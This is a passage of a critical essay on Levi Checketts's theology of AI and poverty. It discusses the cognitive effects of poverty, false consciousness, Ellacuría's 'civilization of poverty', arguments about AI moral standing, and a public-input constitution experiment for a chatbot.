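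Later evidence is mixed. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to be tested shortly before or shortly after payday. They found no difference between the groups in cognitive performance or the quality of decisions. People tested before payday were more impatient for money, but no more impatient about when to do a tedious task, which suggests that they simply needed the cash. A payday changes a family's finances less than a harvest does, so both results may be right.

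Even if Mani and colleagues are right, they found a strain on attention that eases when money arrives, which is very different from a distinct account of what counts as knowledge. Stark and colleagues also cite Shah and colleagues (2018), who found that poorer people are more likely to consider costs when making decisions. So the poor may calculate more than the rich do, at least about money, because they have to.

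That leaves Checketts with a weaker claim that is much easier to defend. Poor people know things about living on very little that most software developers don't, and a choice that looks foolish to a developer may be the right one. Even if the cleaner doesn't have a different epistemology, developers have good reason to ask her before designing an app that criticizes her for buying single tickets.

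### Differences among the poor

Checketts grants that "there is no one poverty". A disabled peasant widow in El Salvador, a child working in a factory in Nepal and a low-income Black family in the United States are poor in different ways. The films and television he uses in chapter 4 are just as varied, and include *Squid Game*, in which desperate Koreans play children's games to the death for money, and *Lady Bird*, whose heroine is a nurse's daughter at a Catholic school in Sacramento.

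Checketts's own evidence suggests that the differences among poor people are substantial. He reports that Americans' views of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, followed ethnicity more closely than income. Poor white people were split almost evenly, while support was stronger among poor Black people. If race predicts poor people's views on their own health care better than poverty does, it is hard to speak of a single epistemology of the poor.

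Attributing a single way of thinking to poor people would also bring back an old stereotype. The anthropologist Oscar Lewis proposed in 1959 that there is a "culture of poverty". He later argued that poor families adapt to hardship by living for the present, and that their children absorb this outlook by the age of six or seven and so cannot take full advantage of better opportunities later. Other people used the idea to blame the poor for staying poor. Checketts blames the rich, but he describes poor people much as the stereotype does, with a short-term outlook, unhealthy food and money spent on treats.

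Changing who gets the blame does not fix this, because Lewis also thought that hardship came first. Checketts is close to Lewis if the way of thinking outlasts the hardship. If it fades once people have money, as the Indian farmers' difficulties did, "epistemology" is too grand a word for it.

### Poor people who hold bourgeois values

Traina objects that the book does not address the likelihood that some poor people would embrace bourgeois values. Checketts did discuss such people in *Artificial Intelligence and the Marginalization of the Poor*. He attributes their views partly to "cultural hegemony", in which the upper classes impose their values on other people, whether or not those people benefit. His example is Ronald Reagan's story of the "welfare queen", which he thinks taught many poor Americans that government aid is for lazy people. He also takes the idea of "false consciousness"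 from the Marxist philosopher György Lukács, using it to mean believing that one has more freedom and opportunity than one really has.

If used carelessly, this reply makes the theory impossible to disprove, because the theory can then explain any opinion a poor person holds. A poor woman who wants higher benefits has seen through the system, while her sister, who thinks benefits make people lazy, has been taught to think so by the rich. Checketts began to wonder about his family's politics in a college course, but if class shapes what people believe, it shapes what professors believe too.

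The idea of false consciousness can be used fairly because, as Checketts describes it, it involves a mistake about facts. Researchers can correct the mistake and see whether the person's politics change. Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso (2018), whom Checketts cites on America's low social mobility, did something similar in *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution*. They gave people in five countries pessimistic information about social mobility. Left-wing respondents then supported more redistribution, but right-wing respondents did not, possibly because they see government as the problem. The sample was not limited to poor people, but the result suggests that opposition to redistribution does not always depend on optimism about one's own chances. A poor person who knows how unlikely they are to move up and still opposes higher benefits should count as evidence against Checketts.

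Checketts argues that however we measure poverty, the people at the very bottom will be those "whose realities cannot be put to words" (p. 94). Anyone who can write a memoir or argue with a theologian is already better off than someone who can't. That includes Checketts, whose family owned its home for most of his childhood. Surveys can partly make up for this, since a researcher can record that a child is underweight without anyone describing hunger. But they can't supply the child's view of what a good life or an intelligent decision would be, which is the knowledge Checketts wants to bring into the design of AI. He therefore warns well-off readers that listening to some poor people won't give them the full picture (p. 184).

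## The option for the poor, machine personhood and an AI built by the poor

Chapter 5 discusses the Luddites, poor English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s and were defeated. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. In Boguslav's account, Checketts writes that "AI is for the interests of the rich" (p. 131) and then looks to religion for a different standard. He quotes Jesus's blessing on the poor in Luke's Gospel. He also cites Friedrich Nietzsche, a critic of Christianity, for the view that the Bible reverses the morality of the strong (p. 133).

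### A test for new technology

Checketts told Living Lutheran that his rule of thumb is to judge a technology by what it does to the poor, and to pause, resist or drastically change it if it harms them. By this rule, Indiana's welfare system, which cut people off from food and medical care, clearly needs drastic change.

Checketts wants a pause wherever we can't say "unequivocally" that the poor benefit. Togo's model, which used phone data to target cash aid during the pandemic, is a harder case for this rule. It did better than the government's alternative but still missed some poor people, and pausing it would have left people without cash. The rule should compare a system with the available alternatives, since a flawed system may still be better for the poor than any of them.

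The rule also needs a time limit. Mobile phones were a luxury for business people in the 1980s, so a Christian applying the rule then would have paused. But in 2016 the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in *Science* that M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, had lifted 194,000 households out of poverty. Pausing is still good advice if it means finding out who could lose before signing a billion-dollar contract.

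In *Artificial Intelligence and the Marginalization of the Poor*, Checketts wants Christians to ask not only about money but also whether AI will help give an authentic voice to people who have none. He told Living Lutheran that *Poor Technology* pretty well refutes the idea that AI can do this, and that he is "even more cynical" about whether AI helps anyone recognise the dignity of the poor.

Checketts treats the question of voice too quickly. A tenant who struggles with formal English can use a chatbot to turn an angry note into a letter that the housing office will take seriously. Checketts could answer that the office listens only because the letter no longer sounds like the tenant. That is a real loss, but a tenant facing eviction may well think the letter is worth it.

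### The civilization of poverty

Checketts borrows an idea from two Jesuits in El Salvador to say what technology should be for. Ignacio Ellacuría ran the Jesuit university in San Salvador until soldiers murdered him there in 1989, along with five other Jesuits and two women. Jon Sobrino, who lived in the same community, was abroad at the time and has since developed Ellacuría's ideas.

Ellacuría contrasted a "civilization of wealth", which runs on accumulating capital, with a "civilization of poverty", which puts everyone's basic needs first. Despite the name, he didn't want anyone to go hungry. He argued that the earth doesn't have the resources for everyone to live as the rich do, so that way of life can't be the goal for humanity. In his Brazilian lecture, Checketts adds Sobrino's complaint that "development" usually means copying the rich industrial countries.

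Checketts associates the dream of full automation with wealth, calling it "a utopia told from the impoverished imagination of the industrial upper class" (p. 139). He admits that the civilization of poverty is just as utopian, but thinks it is truer to Christianity, in which God promises that the last shall be first.

The obvious objection is that copying rich countries has worked. The World Bank estimates that the share of the world's people living in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth in 2019. Much of that fall came from industrial growth in China. Checketts concedes part of this. He cites the human rights scholar Jack Donnelly's observation that a country may need a certain level of development to support human rights fully, but replies that developing for the sake of rights is very different from developing for its own sake.

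With that concession, the civilization of poverty doesn't rule out much technology. A program that designs malaria drugs would fit in well. Checketts says in the same lecture that AI has been tremendously valuable to scientists and doctors, so his objection is to companies' reasons for building it and to what they neglect in the meantime.

### Idols and the image of God

Checketts also asks why anyone would find rights for AI more urgent than the suffering of the people around them. His answer starts from the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner's description of AI as a "techno-mirror" in which people see themselves. The Catholic philosopher Jean-Luc Marion distinguishes an idol, which reflects the viewer's own gaze, from an icon, which points beyond itself to something nobody can fully grasp. Checketts thinks AI is an idol in this sense and that human beings, made in God's image, are icons.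 He told Living Lutheran that "icons of the Almighty sleep on our sidewalks".

Checketts explains the difference with two stories. In *Pinocchio*, a craftsman makes a creature, teaches it to be like him and feels good about himself when it turns out well. In Edgar Allan Poe's "William Wilson", a man meets his double and can't bear to live in the same world as him. Checketts compares AI to Pinocchio and the poor to the double. An AI has no lice and doesn't sleep on park benches or turn down half-hearted charity, so educated people find it much easier to accept as one of their own.

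This is a good explanation of why chatbots make comfortable company. It is less convincing about the philosophers who take AI's moral standing seriously, because several of them came to the subject from work on animals. Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics, for example, led the 2021 review that persuaded the British government to recognise crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient, and people don't generally see a flattering picture of themselves in these animals.

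### Speaking for the poor

Checketts thinks theologians, too, have projected their own concerns onto the poor. He told AI and Faith that Catholic theology tends to talk about the poor rather than with them, and in the Brazilian lecture he makes the same complaint about Gustavo Gutiérrez, the Peruvian priest whose *A Theology of Liberation* (1971) gave liberation theology its name. Gutiérrez adopted the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire's idea of "conscientization", in which poor people come to understand the causes of their poverty. Checketts calls this paternalistic because it assumes a well-meaning professional is the right person to tell the poor why they are poor.

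The criticism is partly unfair. Freire attacked teachers who treat pupils as empty containers, and wanted teachers and pupils to learn from each other. Gutiérrez spent decades as a parish priest in a poor district of Lima. In the 1970s the Nicaraguan priest Ernesto Cardenal recorded peasants and fishermen discussing the Gospels and published the conversations as *The Gospel in Solentiname*. He still chose what to print, but the speakers were poor people talking mainly to each other, which is close to what Checketts says is missing.

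Traina suggests, though only in a parenthesis, that Black, womanist and mujerista theologies might have eased Checketts's pessimism. It is a good suggestion. Womanist theology starts from the lives of Black women, and mujerista theology from those of Latinas in the United States. Ada María Isasi-Díaz, who founded mujerista theology, interviewed ordinary Latinas and treated their accounts of daily life as a source of theology alongside scripture. Katie Cannon, one of the first womanist ethicists, grew up in a segregated mill town in North Carolina. These writers had a method for the task Checketts calls impossible, and they had the firsthand knowledge of how race changes poverty that he says he lacks.

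Traina's other, deeper objection is that the book may simply return to the approach of Pope Leo XIII, who in 1891 appealed to capital to treat labour better. In Checketts's conclusion, poor people tell their stories and the upper classes learn to listen in silence. He writes that "true conversion" requires the upper classes to recognise their own ignorance (pp. 190–191). But a software executive who listens and weeps still decides what to build after returning to work.

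Leo XIII offered workers more than this. His encyclical *Rerum Novarum* also defended workers' associations and called on the state to protect wage earners, so workers would have had some power even if their employers never had a change of heart. Checketts, who has sat on a union bargaining team, knows the difference between having that power and relying on an employer's goodwill. The book's only comparable proposal, the poor AI, is a thought experiment.

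Since the book came out, the Vatican has moved close to Checketts on some points. *Antiqua et Nova*, its 2025 note on AI, grounds a person's worth in being made by God, not in cognitive achievements, and measures how well people use AI by whether they include the most vulnerable. However, the note treats intelligence as essential to how human beings are in God's image, whereas Checketts stresses that the Bible never makes intelligence a condition of dignity. *The Vatican speaks out*, by the Italian news agency 9colonne, sums up the note as saying that nobody should consider AI a person or deify it. Leo XIV (2025) comes closest to the book in *Dilexi te*, an exhortation on love for the poor, when he writes that people who have never had to survive in hardship have much to learn from the wisdom of those who have. Fides' *Dilexi Te, the first Apostolic Exhortation of Pope Leo XIV* notes that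 he counts the elderly, the sick and migrants among the poor, which is broader than Checketts's definition. Leo XIV then signed his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, so he too presents AI as a successor to the labour question of 1891.

### Would a clever machine outrank a poor person?

Near the end of the book, Checketts objects that people who call AI conscious, or who want human rights or legal independence for it, are asking for something that poor people do not always get (p. 177). The Brazilian lecture contains a fuller version of this argument about personhood.

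1. People who want moral standing for AI want it because AI is intelligent.
2. The intelligence they have in mind is the mathematical and verbal kind that schools teach and IQ tests measure.
3. Moral worth rises and falls with this intelligence.
4. Poor people often show less of it, because of hunger, poor schooling, speech that others consider crude, or a need to put this week first.
5. So the poor rank below the machines.

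Checketts rejects the conclusion. He wants readers to see where it comes from and give up the idea that worth depends on intelligence.

The argument depends on the claim that a being's worth rises and falls with its intelligence. Even if intelligence is enough to give a being moral standing, it doesn't follow that a less intelligent being has less standing. A passport proves citizenship, but people without passports aren't necessarily foreigners. Immanuel Kant, whom Checketts lists among the offenders, thought that every rational being has a dignity beyond price, so a farm labourer who can't read has as much of it as a professor.

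Checketts has strong historical evidence that people nevertheless do rank each other this way. He points to American laws that allowed the forced sterilisation of people whom officials judged mentally deficient. The best-known victim was Carrie Buck, a poor foster child in Virginia who became pregnant after a rape. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the order to sterilise her, on the theory that she, her mother and her baby were all "imbeciles". The baby later made her school's honour roll. Officials used a standard of intelligence against a poor family, exactly as Checketts fears. But they did so decades before anybody built an AI, so the case can't show that talk of AI rights makes such treatment more likely.

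The claim that AI's moral standing rests on its intelligence is the weakest part of the argument. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Birch, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally, because they might be conscious, and so able to suffer, or "robustly agentic", which means roughly that they pursue their own goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. Being good at mathematics is not the same as being conscious or robustly agentic.

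If moral standing depends on whether a being can suffer, comparing the poor with machines does not diminish the poor, since people suffer from hunger whatever their schooling. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, cited possible suffering when it gave some models the ability to end abusive conversations. It pointed to signs of apparent distress in tests and said it was highly uncertain whether the models have any moral standing.

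Checketts knows that philosophers talk about pleasure and pain, but he treats John Stuart Mill and Peter Singer as part of the same tradition of ranking minds. This is unfair to Singer's main argument, that equal suffering deserves equal weight whoever suffers it, though it is fairer to his view that killing is generally worse when the victim is aware of having a future. The agency argument for AI deserves the same suspicion. If beings that plan ahead were given extra consideration, people who live from day to day would have reason to worry, at least if others mistook their circumstances for an inability to plan.

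Checketts's argument would be better if it treated intelligence as evidence for moral standing and not the reason for it. People can't observe others' suffering directly, so they rely on what others tell them. In a 2024 study of 300 Americans, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that two thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. Birch warns that what chatbots write about their feelings is poor evidence, because they have learned from human descriptions of feelings. A chatbot can therefore fluently describe pain it may not feel. If people listen first to whoever is most eloquent, they will listen to chatbots before the people Checketts worries about most, who can't put their lives into words.

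Legal rights are separate from moral personhood. Checketts acknowledges that the law treats corporations as persons although almost nobody thinks they are persons morally. In 2017, when Saudi women still couldn't drive, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot made in Hong Kong. He is right to find this grotesque, but it was a publicity stunt at an investment conference and involved no theory of intelligence.

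Checketts is open to eventually extending moral concern to AI. He told AI and Faith that he partly agrees with the philosopher Francesca Ferrando, who wants to extend the moral circle to animals, the earth and even AI. But he worries that most people lack the energy for so much concern and will direct it to AI instead of the poor. In the lecture he says more bluntly that we should give human rights to all humans before extending them to anything else.

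Taken literally, that would mean waiting forever, and concern for one group doesn't always take away from concern for another. In 1874 a church worker in New York found a poor child, Mary Ellen Wilson, whose foster mother beat her. The authorities wouldn't act, so the worker went to Henry Bergh, the founder of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Bergh helped remove the girl from the home, and the case led to the first society for protecting children. Checketts hopes for something similar when he praises Pope Francis for tying care for the environment to care for the poor.

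### Building a poor AI

As an alternative, Checketts imagines a poor AI, which would take the perspective of the poor seriously at every stage from funding to deployment. He doubts this can be done, but thinks the exercise shows what listening to the poor would involve.

Funding comes first because, as chapter 3 argues, whoever pays chooses the goal. Poor people can't raise the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a leading model. They could pool enough to adapt one that is free to download, perhaps through a credit union or a tenants' association, but they would inherit whatever biases its makers had put into it. A foundation or a government could pay for more, but the AI might then serve the funder instead of the poor.

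At the research stage, poor people would choose the problem. Checketts complains that American society pursues welfare fraud harder than wage theft, in which employers fail to pay what they owe, although he says wage theft is the costliest form of theft in the country. A welfare office might ask for software that flags suspicious claims. Cleaners and kitchen workers might prefer software that uses much the same mathematics to check their employers for underpayment, by comparing shifts with payslips.

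Poor people already help train AI, but they can do so without having much say in how it behaves. Checketts mentions the Kenyan workers who read obscene text to make ChatGPT safer, some of whom developed psychological problems. *Time* reported in 2023 that the workers took home less than $2 an hour. They applied categories that other people had written, whereas in an AI built by the poor they would write the categories themselves and decide, for example, whether a blunt answer in everyday speech is good or bad.

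Whatever the poor gained by building the AI could be lost in how it was deployed. If a housing authority bought the finished system and used it to screen tenants, the poor would have helped to build a tool that was used against them. To prevent this, they would need the power to refuse a customer, hear appeals and switch the system off. They would also disagree with each other, and those with the time and confidence to attend meetings would tend to win.

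Checketts's more basic reservation is that a poor AI "still suggests the answer to the problem of poverty is mathematical rather than motivational", as he told AI and Faith. He says we already have the resources and lack only the interest. Recent changes in American child poverty support him. By the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts government benefits, child poverty fell to 5.2% in 2021, when Congress temporarily expanded a tax credit for parents, and rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the expansion ended. The fall didn't require an algorithm. But Togo's government had the will and some money and still didn't know whom to pay, which suggests that calculation can help once somebody has decided to act.

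### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes an experiment that gave the public a say in a model's values. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants used a website to propose rules and vote on each other's, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses in training to criticise and revise its own answers.

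They then compared the resulting model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard stereotype test, including socioeconomic status. So a company can train a model on values from outside the company without making it less capable.

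Poor people very probably took part, because the researchers tried to match the population by income as well as by age, gender and region. About 11% of Americans were officially poor at the time, which would mean roughly 110 of the participants. But the exercise was online and in written English. It largely excluded people who sleep rough or can't read, and entirely excluded the workers in Nairobi.

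The search for broad support also works against a minority. Suppose all 110 poor participants wanted a rule, and 40% of the other 890 agreed. The rule would have 466 votes out of 1,000 and would probably fail. To guard against this, the researchers used software to sort participants into groups that voted alike, and they favoured statements that every group supported. That would protect the poor only if they voted as a group, as they might if Checketts is right that they share a way of thinking. Comparing votes with incomes would be a simple way to test that claim.

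The participants had no control over Anthropic's funding, its research or what it did with the results. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.
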